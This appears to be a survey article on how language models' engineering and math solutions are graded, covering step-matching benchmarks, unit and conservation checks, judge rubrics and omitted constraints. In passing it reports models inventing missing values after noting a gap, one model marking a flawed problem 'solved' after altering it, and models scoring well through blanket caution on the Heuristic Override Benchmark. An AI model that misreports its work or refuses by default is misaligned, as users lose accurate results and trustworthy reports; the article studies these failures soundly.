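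Searching for numbers in any order avoids much of this, but not all. Experts who reviewed the judge's "missing" rulings decided in about a third of their readings that the solution's method didn't need the milestone. Claude Sonnet 5 has significantly higher coverage than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when coverage is measured by the matching program alone, but the difference disappears when unnecessary milestones are excluded. Sonnet's higher score came from following the reference more closely, not from better reasoning.

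Even a correct final answer can lose credit for its form. For a signal-processing question, a model gave cos(πn/8) where the reference had cos(15πn/8). The two are equal for every whole number n, the only values the problem uses, but the grading program compared the numbers inside the expressions and gave half marks. Such cases are uncommon. Excluding answers that experts considered partly correct, the program agreed with the experts 98.6% of the time.

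### Wrong principles behind right numbers

To measure what the checks miss, the researchers had five other models answer 60 of the problems and asked the fifteen experts to label every step of the 300 solutions. The experts found 178 faulty steps in solutions with right answers, and 175 of those steps were calculation slips.

The arithmetic and judged checks together found 36% of those faulty steps, and 70% of their flags were correct. The 43% for the arithmetic program alone comes from a later run with different flags, so adding the judge did not necessarily make the result worse. Process reward models did no better at avoiding false alarms. About three-quarters of the flags the best one raised in correct answers were wrong.

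The labels contained hardly any wrong principles behind right answers, so Gull and colleagues planted some. They took 60 clean solutions and misstated one rule, criterion or formula in each without changing a digit. In one, the task was to find the flow in a rectangular channel. This requires the hydraulic radius, which is the area of the flowing water divided by the length of channel wall and bed that it touches. The original step was

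R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m

and the altered one was

R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m

The written formula is now inverted, but the numbers are still calculated from the correct one. The arithmetic is right, and every milestone and the final answer match the reference.

The programs caught none of the 60 misstated rules. Four language models also read each altered step on its own, along with 60 steps that contained a wrong digit instead.

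| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Wrong digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged a step that the researchers had left unchanged, so there were no false alarms. The judges were cautious and might have caught more with a prompt that encouraged more suspicion. The best result rises to 33 of 60 if every step they labelled "other" is counted as a catch.

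A solution can state a wrong principle and still get every number right in two ways. The model may write one rule and calculate with another, as in the channel problem, or the wrong rule may give the right result in this case. Suppose a model always sets a rod's effective length equal to its real length. That is correct for pinned ends, so the model gets 3.88 kN and matches every milestone. If the ends were built in, the model would still get 3.88 kN, although the rod could carry 15.5 kN.

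The researchers created only the first kind, by editing text after a model had calculated correctly. They don't establish how often models do this unprompted, but the expert labels suggest it is rare on textbook problems. The second kind is harder to count because the written solution may contain no false statement. A checker can look for it by rerunning the template with different end supports, which takes almost no extra work once the template exists.

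### Weights and tolerances in thermodynamics

Düzkar (2026), in *ThermoQA*, also checks steps against computed values, in 293 thermodynamics questions. They range from looking up a property of steam to analysing a whole power plant, and software for the properties of real fluids supplies the reference values. The longer questions have between 5 and 60 numerical steps, each with a weight:

score = total weight of the correct steps / total weight of all steps

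Early values, such as the properties of the steam entering a turbine, have weights of 1 or 2. Final results, such as the efficiency of the plant, have weights of 4 to 6. If the rod's area had a weight of 1, its stress and second moment 2 each, and its buckling load 5, the stress-only chain would score 3/10 instead of the 2/4 it gets with equal weights. This seems fairer, because the chain omits the buckling load, which determines whether the rod is safe.

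Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 94.1%, and MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest, 73.0%. Both did well on looking up properties, where Opus 4.6 scored 96.4% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 85.2%. On the analysis of whole systems, Opus 4.6 scored only slightly lower, at 93.6%, while MiniMax M2.5 fell to 52.7%.

In the compressor questions, comparison with a reference does catch a wrong principle, because the error changes the number. A real compressor needs more work than an ideal one, so an engineer divides the ideal work by the efficiency, but multiplies for a turbine because a real one delivers less work than an ideal one. Models often confuse the two rules. With an ideal work of 40 kJ/kg and an efficiency of 0.8, a compressor needs 50 kJ/kg, but a model that multiplies gets 32 kJ/kg and fails the step.

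Partial credit can make harder questions look easier. Grok 4 scored 82.2% on questions that asked only for an energy balance, and 94.3% on those that also asked how much useful work the process wasted. Düzkar explains that the extra steps are weighted heavily in the score but mostly require the model to put numbers it already has into simple formulas.

The tolerance is also much looser than EngTrace's. A value passes if it is within 2% of the reference or differs from it by no more than 0.5. Düzkar noticed that this accepted efficiencies that were off by more than 20%, and tightened the absolute limit to 0.02 for quantities without units. As described, the looser rule still applies to the volume of a kilogram of steam. At 400 °C and 50 times atmospheric pressure, that volume is about 0.058 m³, so any answer up to 0.558 m³ would pass.

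EngTrace measured the effect of loosening the tolerance for a match. It compared how many milestones a solution matched from its own problem with how many it matched from other problems of the same template. The difference fell from 0.705 at a tolerance of 0.5% to 0.568 at 2%, because more of the matches were coincidences.

### Reaching every milestone and still failing

High coverage doesn't guarantee a right answer, even if every milestone is correct. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 354 mathematics problems. A strong model wrote a list of milestones for each problem, and a program checked all answers. Six other models then tried each milestone as a separate question. They also tried the whole problem without help, with the milestones, and with the milestones and all their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each task, and one correct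 attempt counted as success.

On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers. The range was 24% to 37% after the researchers removed cases that a review had flagged as grading errors. This kind of failure was the most common for all six models. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem when given both answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the same problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

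These percentages don't apply to mathematics in general. Wang and colleagues chose problems that a small Qwen model had failed to solve as a whole, though it could solve their milestones, so the set was bound to contain many such failures. They also omitted the last step, which combines the milestones into the answer, from both the list and the separate questions because it would have given the answer away. Some models may therefore have failed because that last step was hard in itself, not because they are poor at combining results.

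EngTrace has a few similar cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 reaching every milestone in 11 of its 20 wrong answers. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong only because certain questions require an exact number of digits, and the check rejects a value that is otherwise close enough.

The last step in the rod problem is to compare the load with the buckling load. A model could calculate all four milestones correctly, including the buckling load of 3.88 kN, and still call the rod safe at 10 kN. Its coverage would be 4/4. Opus 5 made the same kind of mistake with Yang and Wang's overloaded steel beams.

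## Units, conservation laws and other physical tests

An engineer with a new design has no reference derivation to check a solution against, but can still test whether the solution obeys the laws of physics. A force must come out in newtons, and water that enters a tank must either leave it or stay inside. Each of these tests misses some kinds of error.

### Dimensions

To check an equation's dimensions, replace each quantity with its units and simplify. Both sides must have the same units, and so must any terms that the equation adds together. In Euler's formula, P = π²EI/L², E is in N/mm², I in mm⁴ and L in mm, so the units of P are

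(N/mm²) × mm⁴ / mm² = N

A model that forgot to square the length would get N·mm, which isn't a unit of force.

A units check can't detect a wrong pure number, because pure numbers have no units. For other end supports, Euler's formula becomes P = π²EI/(KL)², where K is 1 for pinned ends and 2 for a rod fixed at one end and free at the other, like a flagpole. Supported like a flagpole, the steel rod buckles at 0.97 kN, a quarter of the 3.88 kN for pinned ends, but both results are in units of force. If a model used the pinned formula for the flagpole, a load of 3 kN would appear safe, although it is more than three times what the rod can carry.

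The check also misses a wrong quantity that has the right units. If a model uses the rod's 10 mm radius where the formula needs its 20 mm diameter, the buckling load falls to a sixteenth, or 0.24 kN. Different physical quantities can also share units. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but the gray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs, while the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is. The grading program in *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a set of medical radiation problems, treats them as different quantities.

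A program can check arithmetic and units well. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model must write each step as an operation with named inputs, a result and a unit. A program repeats the calculation and compares the units, treating a joule as equivalent to a kg·m²/s². It discards steps that fail, and a process reward model scores the rest.

To train that scorer, Zi and colleagues created 140,000 faulty steps that the program accepts. Some use the wrong formula from the right field. Others swap one input for another with the same unit, such as the initial velocity for the final velocity. In both cases, software recalculates the result so the arithmetic is correct.

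On ProcessBench, adding the program raised the scorer's average balanced F1 from 68.8% to 74.2%. ProcessBench contains mathematics problems with few units, so most of the gain probably came from checking the arithmetic. On science problems the gain was 3.6 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models' physical reasoning fails mainly through structural and dimensional errors. But they didn't test the unit check separately, so checking the arithmetic could explain that gain too. Gull and colleagues' experts blamed wrong units for under 1% of wrong answers to engineering problems, so a unit check may be easy to run but is unlikely to find many errors.

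The program also needs the right units for the inputs. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a system that searches data for physical scaling laws. A language model assigns each quantity a list of exponents. For a force in newtons (kg·m/s²), these would be 1 for mass, 1 for length and −2 for time. The system compares each exponent with documented values and by default allows the model two revisions.

### Direction

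Engineers can often predict the sign of a result, or which way it should change, before they calculate it. Doubling the rod's length should cut its buckling load to a quarter, so changing the length, as suggested earlier, can expose the stress-only chain. But a result that has the right sign or changes in the right direction can still be the wrong size.

One of Yang and Wang's problems concerns a loaded beam on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The mechanics imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm, which is impossible. Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact with the bed. Claude Fable 5.1 identified the contradiction, ignored the gauge and solved the corrected problem, but still reported the original as "solved".

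Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject flawed problems in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected problem instead. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it. In a later run, changing the status option from "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asking for the type of defect raised Opus 5's rejections from 12 to 30 out of 30. But three of the four models that Yang and Wang tested this way solved fewer of the valid problems.

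### Order of magnitude

A rough calculation with rounded numbers catches large slips. For the rod, π² is about 10, E is 200,000, I is about 8,000 and L² is 4,000,000, so the buckling load should be about

10 × 200,000 × 8,000 / 4,000,000 = 4,000 N

A model that entered the length as 2 instead of 2,000 would get a load a million times too large, which an estimate would catch. But the estimate uses the same formula as the full calculation, so it can't show that the formula is wrong. It is also too rough to catch small errors.

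Nusrat evaluated an even simpler test, which does no calculation and flags a result only if it falls outside the middle 95% of correct answers to similar problems. It caught 37% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct results. The five best language models, which could work through the problem, caught at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms. Most of the planted errors were large, which made them easier to catch.

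Smaller errors can matter too. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so some treatment calculations need a correction because the calibration point is slightly further from the source than the patient's tumour. Omitting this correction changes the machine setting by only 3.0% to 6.5% and doesn't affect the units. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted it from 19 of 20 such calculations.

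Models sometimes missed this error in someone else's work even when they avoided it in their own. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, but it and two other models each accepted 16 to 18 of 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all of its own calculations, but when it saw only the final results, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong ones.

### Limiting cases and the range of a formula

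Another test is to push one quantity to an extreme where the answer is obvious. As the rod gets longer, its buckling load should approach zero, as Euler's formula predicts. As the rod gets shorter, the formula gives a load that grows without limit, but a real rod would yield at 78.5 kN. The formula must therefore stop applying below some length.

To find out where, the engineer has to check the conditions the formula depends on. The Purdue rule used earlier requires this rod to be at least about 630 mm long.

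Neither test detects a wrong constant. The flagpole formula gives a quarter of the pinned formula's load, so both loads approach zero in the same limit.

A simplified formula can also be accurate for one quantity and far off for another. Yang and Wang describe a curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through when a force pushes on its middle. A textbook shortcut that describes the strip's deformation with a single basic shape gets the critical force right to within 0.3%, but its bending moment at the clamps is off by 68%. An engineer who checked only the force would have good reason to trust the shortcut, and would then design the clamps for the wrong moment.

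### Conservation

To check conservation of mass or energy, draw an imaginary boundary around the system. Whatever enters, minus whatever leaves, must equal the change inside. Suppose 2 kg of water per second at 80 °C mixes with 1 kg per second at 20 °C, with no heat loss. The mixture's temperature should be

(2 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 3 = 60 °C

A model that simply averages 80 and 20 gets 50 °C, and a sixth of the energy, measured from 0 °C, goes missing.

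If the two streams instead exchange heat through a wall without mixing, a model might claim that the hot one leaves at 85 °C and the cold one at 10 °C. The energy balances, because 2 × 85 + 1 × 10 is also 180. But the direction test shows that the result is impossible, since heat would have to flow from the cold stream to the hot one without any work.

*Automating Physics-Based Reasoning for SysML Model Validation* (2025) applies conservation checks to engineering diagrams in SysML, a language for describing systems. The checks flag mass or energy that leaves without a matching input or enters without a matching output, and materials that change state without gaining or losing energy. They are qualitative, so a diagram with the right kinds of flow in the wrong amounts would probably pass.

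*EngiAgent* (2026), a system of language models for open-ended engineering problems, leaves the check to a judge. The judge's instructions class the complete omission of energy conservation, or of the balance between supply and demand, as a catastrophic error, but call for more leniency after repeated rounds of checking. This stops the system from getting stuck on a false alarm, but it could also let through a solution that keeps failing because it is wrong.

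### Marking an engineering solution in stages

*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) combines several physical tests with a judge. Its benchmark, EngVQA, has 696 problems with text and technical diagrams, from dynamics, thermodynamics, fluid mechanics, heat and mass transfer, and mechanics of materials. In one problem, a piston compresses a gas until the piston hits stops inside the cylinder, after which the volume is constant. A model missed the stops in the diagram and treated the pressure as constant throughout.

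The marking system, EngJudge, requires a solution in eight stages: problem characterization, assumptions, visual interpretation, equation selection, logical reasoning, algebra, physical interpretation and final answer. A judge with access to the reference solution marks each stage separately out of 10, deducting 2 points for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one.

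Some errors also cap a stage's score. A dimensionally inconsistent equation or a physically impossible final answer, such as a negative absolute temperature, limits the score to 2. An invalid physical model or boundary condition limits it to 4. The paper gives conflicting limits for a wrong governing equation: 3 in one table and 0 in the judge's instructions.

EngJudge then reduces each stage's score according to the stages it depends on, which the paper calls its parents:

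S = Y × (mean parent score) / 10

Y is the score for the stage itself, S is the adjusted score, and the parent scores are themselves adjusted.

Suppose a model assumes that the steel rod has built-in ends, although the problem says they are pinned. An assumption that contradicts the problem costs 7 points. The model then chooses the correct formula for built-in ends and calculates without error. If each stage depends only on the one before it, and everything before the assumptions was perfect, the scores are:

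| Stage | Own score, Y | Parent score | Adjusted score, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Equation selection | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Algebra | 10 | 3 | 3 |

One mistake lowers the average from 7.7 to 3 because the rule also penalizes the sound work that follows it. Like the strict marking in Hard2Verify, the rule is more useful for deciding which results to trust than for finding the fault. The judge may also deduct points because the formula differs from the reference, in which case the solution would lose points twice for the same mistake.

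Small errors also add up quickly. If eight stages formed a single chain and each had one minor error, the average would fall from 8 to about 4.2. EngJudge's actual graph has parallel branches, so the effect is weaker.

Finally, EngJudge deducts points for missing stages and reduces the total for problems with the solution as a whole. Incompleteness and wordiness can each reduce the score by up to half, but violating a physical law, such as conservation of energy, reduces it by only 10% in this step. It is strange for an engineering test to allow a larger penalty here for wordiness than for physical impossibility.

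Wasiq and colleagues tested only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main judge. They compared EngJudge with a single-pass judge that scored all eight stages in one reply. Their results show where the fall in the scores came from.

| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass judge | 8.00 | 5.75 |
| Each stage judged separately | 7.19 | 5.18 |
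| After multiplying by parent scores | 5.03 | 3.48 |
| After missing-stage and whole-solution deductions | 2.87 | 1.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 5.13 points. Judging the stages separately accounts for 0.81 of those points, and the multiplication and the final deductions account for 2.16 each. The researchers say that single-pass judges are too lenient, and separate judging did find more faults, but more than four-fifths of the fall came from how EngJudge combines and adjusts the scores. Without the multiplication, the final score would have been 4.12.

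The scores also depend heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.86 in a single pass but only 0.95 under EngJudge, a third of its EngJudge score with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. These low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models reason. Both models are also well behind today's best.

Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge and human graders, but the graders did not assign their own scores. Nine students reviewed four problems each, rating EngJudge's score for each stage or check on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high". The researchers converted each rating into a change of at most 2 points, added it to EngJudge's score, and used the result as the human score.

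The two sets of scores were therefore bound to be similar. If EngJudge's scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, students who chose ratings at random would still have produced a correlation of roughly 0.93. The share of cases in which they chose "about right", 48.9%, is more informative. The students had also judged each stage right or wrong before they saw its score, but the correlation doesn't use those judgments.

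EngJudge also shows why a program should check the units. Its instructions for marking algebra include this heat-flow calculation:

(50 W/(m·K)) × (2 m²) × (300 − 350 K) / 0.1 m

The critique in the judge's example is right that the student lost a minus sign, but wrong that the answer should be in W·m and that giving it in watts is inconsistent. The units simplify to watts, so the example teaches the judge to reject a correct unit.

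### Rejecting a simulation for the wrong reason

A physical test can show that something is wrong without showing what. Impossible temperatures in a simulation, for example, don't show which line of code is faulty. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, studied whether models that correctly reject faulty simulation code can also identify the defect.

One study used 32 short programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow, and paired each with a faulty version that still ran but had a reversed sign, a spurious term or a disabled operation. Varying the comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions to run it, modify it or analyse its output before giving a final verdict.

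Running the code helped the weaker model most, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when the model worked without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, was already 93% accurate from reading alone and gained only 1.9 points.

Each time a model correctly rejected a faulty program, a judge compared the model's explanation with the program's actual defects. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified none of the actual defects in 31% of these cases and made false claims about the code in 21%. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real defect and made false claims in 3% to 5% of cases. A human expert reviewed 20 explanations and agreed with the judge on whether the model had found a real defect in 19 of them. The expert found fewer false claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash than the judge did, so the 21% figure may be somewhat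 too high.

In one program, a reversed sign made the simulated values grow until the computer could no longer represent them as numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the invalid values and correctly rejected the program, but attributed the error to the formula for the speed of a shock wave, which was correct. An engineer who followed that explanation would have changed the correct formula without fixing the reversed sign.

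Gemini 3.7 Flash made a different mistake with a wave simulation, which contained an extra forcing term that violated conservation laws. The model approved the program after checking that its output matched the expected values, but this check tested behaviour that the faulty program itself produced. Tracking the wave's total energy would have been a better test if the wave was meant to have no outside force or friction, because the energy should then have stayed constant.

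## Constraints the solution never mentions

Physical tests apply only to what a solution calculates, so they can't detect what it leaves out, such as the buckling check for the steel rod.

A missing condition is an omitted constraint if adding it to the solution could change the conclusion, even if it doesn't in the case at hand. At 3 kN, adding a buckling check leaves the verdict "safe" unchanged. But a rod twice as long would buckle at 0.97 kN, and the model would write the same five lines about it because its area, stress and yield strength would be the same. Buckling is therefore an omitted constraint at 3 kN as well as at 10 kN. The colour of the rod's paint is not an omitted constraint, because no colour would make the rod fail.

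This test doesn't limit how many unstated conditions to consider. A fire could soften the steel and a reversing truck could bend the rod, but few engineers would fail a solution for leaving those out. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this difficulty to the frame problem, the classic puzzle in artificial intelligence of working out which of countless unstated conditions are relevant.

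### Where omitted constraints come from

Omitted constraints have four main origins:

- The problem states a constraint and the solution drops it. Suppose a cable must carry 100 A to a machine 50 m away and lose no more than 5 V on the way. A model picks a 25 mm² copper cable because it can carry the current without overheating, and stops there. The current has to flow out and back through 100 m of copper, with a resistance of about 0.07 Ω, so the cable loses about 7 V.
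- Any practitioner would assume the constraint. A model calculates that raising one litre of water per second from a well 12 m deep takes about 120 W. The arithmetic is right, but a suction pump at the top of the well can't do it at any power, because atmospheric pressure pushes water up only about 10 m. Buckling belongs in this group too.
- A formula applies only within limits. The usual formula for a pendulum, T = 2π√(L/g), gives a period of 2.0 s for a length of 1 m, but it assumes small swings. A pendulum released from horizontal takes 2.4 s.
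- The problem lacks data that the answer needs. If the question doesn't describe the rod's end supports, its buckling load could be as low as 0.97 kN or as high as 15.5 kN. Nobody can then say whether it will carry 10 kN, and the model should ask.

A checker can find a dropped constraint by rereading the problem, and can look up the conditions under which a formula holds. Data is missing if the problem allows two values for an unstated quantity and they lead to different answers. The constraints that practitioners take for granted are the hardest to find, because neither the problem nor the solution mentions them.

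### The car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Li and colleagues report that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models. On a single try, 42 of them recommended walking, and when asked ten times, only five were right every time.

The question needs no specialist knowledge or arithmetic. The short distance suggests walking, but a correct answer has to account for the fact that the car must be at the car wash.

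To find out what drives the choice, Li and colleagues studied six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. Averages among the six ranged from 2.2, which means walking is nine times as likely as driving, to 13.8, which means it is about a million times as likely. The researchers then changed one part of the question at a time. Changing the distance moved the score 9 to 38 times as much as changing the goal.

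They also varied the distance from 10 m to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should affect only the coffee-shop answer, but every model switched from walking to driving for the car wash too, at somewhere between 800 m and 3 km. At 10 km all six models would correctly choose driving, but because of the distance rather than the need to have the car at the car wash.

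### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

Li and colleagues then wrote 500 new questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, to see whether the problem goes beyond car washes. Each question offers an option that is tempting because it is closer, faster or cheaper, or because its name sounds right. In most of them, an unstated condition rules that option out. In one, the user has to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether it is quicker to carry it alone or hire movers.

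Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and a question counted as solved only if all ten answers were right. The table shows six of the models. Its last two columns compare questions that contain a constraint with matching questions from which the researchers removed it.

| Model | Solved (all ten tries right) | Single tries right | Solved, constraint present | Solved, constraint removed |
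|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 86.0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.2 | 68.6% | 83.9% | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.2% | 78.4% | 44.4% | 58.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% | 70.3% | 66.9% | 28.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 62.6% | 80.3% | 69.2% | 50.9% |

No model solved more than 75% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most, and on the questions it failed to solve, it still answered correctly in 45% of its tries. An engineer who asks one of these questions once could easily get the right answer from a model that would get it wrong on another try.

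The models did worst on questions where an object had to be in a particular place, as with the car, solving 44% of them on average. They did best, at 72%, when the tempting option physically could not do the job, as with the safe.

Making the wrong option more tempting had no consistent effect. The models solved 63% of the questions with a strong temptation, 56% with a medium one and 60% with a weak one. So the models usually seem to fail because their reasoning omits the constraint, rather than because the temptation outweighs it.

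The effect of hints supports this. A hint draws attention to the constraint without stating it, for example by stressing the words "my car". The models solved 59.2% of the questions without a hint and 74.5% of those with one. The gain of about 15 points is a rough estimate, because there were probably only 37 questions with hints (every model's score on them is a whole number out of 37).

### Right answers that come from caution

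A model could also answer the gun-safe question correctly by always recommending movers. To detect this, Li and colleagues paired many questions with versions that removed the constraint. They replaced the safe with a desk lamp, and in the car-wash example, washing the car would become picking up a gift card. A model that had reasoned about the constraint should change its answer when the constraint is removed.

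Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the questions without the constraint, and the average fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Some of their right answers on the original questions therefore came from a general tendency to choose the more cautious option. Similarly, an engineering model that called every slender rod unsafe would be right about the rod at 10 kN without accounting for buckling, but wrong about the rod at 3 kN.

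The scoring may exaggerate this effect. Li and colleagues note that either answer is acceptable for the desk lamp, but their judge, a language model, compared each reply with a single expected answer. A sensible model might therefore vary its answer over ten tries and fail the question.

Only gpt-oss-120B and its smaller version, gpt-oss-20B, did better without the constraint. The researchers consider this consistent with genuine reasoning, but a tendency to choose the easy option would produce the same pattern, and these two models solved fewer than half of the questions that had the constraint.

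The headline scores also mix missed constraints with needless caution, because at least 162 of the 500 questions contain no hidden constraint.

### Newer models

Li and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, but some newer models still make omissions that take specialist knowledge to notice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always left the distance correction out of Nusrat's radiation calculations, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5 accepted nearly all of Yang and Wang's overloaded beams, and Opus 5.5 accepted none. Results vary so much between closely related models that a good score for one is weak evidence about another.

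### Problems that should stop the analysis

Sometimes a model should point out that a problem has no sensible answer. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 1,129 flawed questions, each paired with the sound question it came from. In one sound question, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives a daughter $700, which leaves $800. The flawed version raises the donation to three-quarters of the rest, which leaves −$200. Not every flaw is clear-cut, since Zaid might have gone into debt. Other questions have missing information, false assumptions, misused units or contradictory conditions.

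A judge gave full credit for identifying the flaw and half credit for a partial or vague diagnosis. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, solved 89% of the original questions but earned only 27% of the credit on the flawed ones. GPT-4o solved slightly fewer originals, 86%, but earned 61% of the credit on the flawed ones, so being good at solving problems didn't make a model good at noticing flaws in them. Grok-3-Reasoning earned the most credit on the flawed questions, 89%.

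Most general-purpose and reasoning models recognised absurdities such as "there are 2.5 people" when they were given the phrase alone, so they often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Some reasoning models instead repeatedly questioned their own reasoning, and one reply to the question about Zaid's salary ran to more than 14,000 tokens.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In each of the four question collections, at most 15% of the flawed versions lacked needed information, so the study is better evidence about contradictions than about missing information.

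*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems with unintentional flaws. The researchers paid mathematicians to write new problems, and reviewers rejected some that contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. The researchers kept 99 of these for the test. Each model had three tries at every problem and scored only if it diagnosed the flaw.

| Model | Sound research-level problems solved | Flawed problems diagnosed | Flawed problems diagnosed at least once in three tries |
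|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

None of the eleven models averaged more than 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5 was the best at diagnosing flaws, although it solved only about a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that rejected every problem would also do well on this test. One would need to know how often GLM-5 rejects sound problems to tell whether it is better at noticing flaws or just more likely to object. Newer models may do better.

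### Noticing a gap and filling it anyway

A model may notice that something is missing and carry on. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, found that models often write a phrase such as "we need to know" in the first half of a reply, then "let us assume", and continue with an invented value. They measured how much of the reply follows the first sign of doubt:

gap ratio = (all tokens − tokens before the first doubt) / all tokens

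A reply of 800 tokens that first expresses doubt at token 400 has a gap ratio of 0.5. In early tests, the ratio was above 0.47, and the models identified fewer than 41% of the incomplete problems as incomplete. A person checking such a reply can search it for "assume" and see whether the problem supports each assumption.

The researchers trained four small models to stop and ask instead. A model earned a reward for asking about a missing premise, and the reward halved with each turn the model took before asking. The model then received the premise and earned another reward if it solved the problem. A penalty for asking about complete problems stopped the model from asking every time.

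On school mathematics problems with a premise removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B originally identified 4.6% as incomplete. A warning that information might be missing raised this to 45.7%, and the training raised it to 90.8%. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the warning alone raised the figure from 28.0% to 81.5%.

In a separate test where half of the problems were complete, the training raised the share of incomplete problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B caught from 42% to 86%. The published figures imply that the share of complete problems it questioned also rose, from about 2% to about 3.5%, a small increase compared with the improvement.

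But the researchers made the problems incomplete by deleting a sentence with a number in it, and that kind of gap tends to stop a calculation. A model can't calculate the rod's stress without the diameter, so it has a reason to request the missing value. The stress calculation doesn't depend on how the ends are supported, so a model can complete it without that information. Training on deleted numbers may therefore do little to prevent omissions like buckling.

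### Checklists

An expert can write down in advance what a good solution must cover. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) warns of "silent violations", in which an answer breaks a constraint and nobody notices. The benchmark has 57,750 questions from nine fields of engineering, with a checklist for each type of task and level of difficulty.

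The undergraduate checklist covers accuracy, units, clarity and whether a reader can trace the steps. It encourages a basic sanity check but doesn't require one. The graduate checklist adds stated assumptions, and the professional one adds realism, including safety and design codes. The stress-only solution at 3 kN could pass the undergraduate checklist. A marker using the professional checklist would have a reason to fail it, but only if the marker knew about buckling.

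When a question states a limit in a simple form, such as a maximum value, a program tries to check the answer against it. A person or a judge checks all other constraints.

In the published tests, GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5, the highest of seven models. Each answer received a single overall grade, and Naser and colleagues don't report a separate rate for silent violations, so a model could have a high average and still make them.

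The judges also compared each answer with a reference written by another language model, GPT-5 Mini. The researchers argue that bad references are rare, because the leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions. Low scores would expose a reference that contradicts the models' answers, but not one that omits the same constraint. If the reference and the answer both leave out buckling, they match and the answer gets a high score.

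### Rubrics for open-ended problems

A rubric is a list of marking criteria, which can be specific to one problem. In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions and adapted the organisers' criteria. These criteria cover four abilities: extracting the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, balancing competing goals and handling uncertainty.

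A simple example adapted from Zhou and colleagues shows why omitted constraints matter. A drone has to fly 6 km at 30 km/h, using 216 W for the uphill half and 180 W for the flat half. Each half takes six minutes, so the flight needs 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours, which is within the battery's 88.8. If the drone also has to fly home at 180 W, it needs another 36 watt-hours, for a total of 75.6. But a 20% reserve for wind and battery ageing, which Zhou and colleagues suggest elsewhere as good practice, leaves only 71 watt-hours, so the drone can't make the round trip without using some of the reserve. Including the return flight and the reserve in the rubric would catch a solution that omits both.

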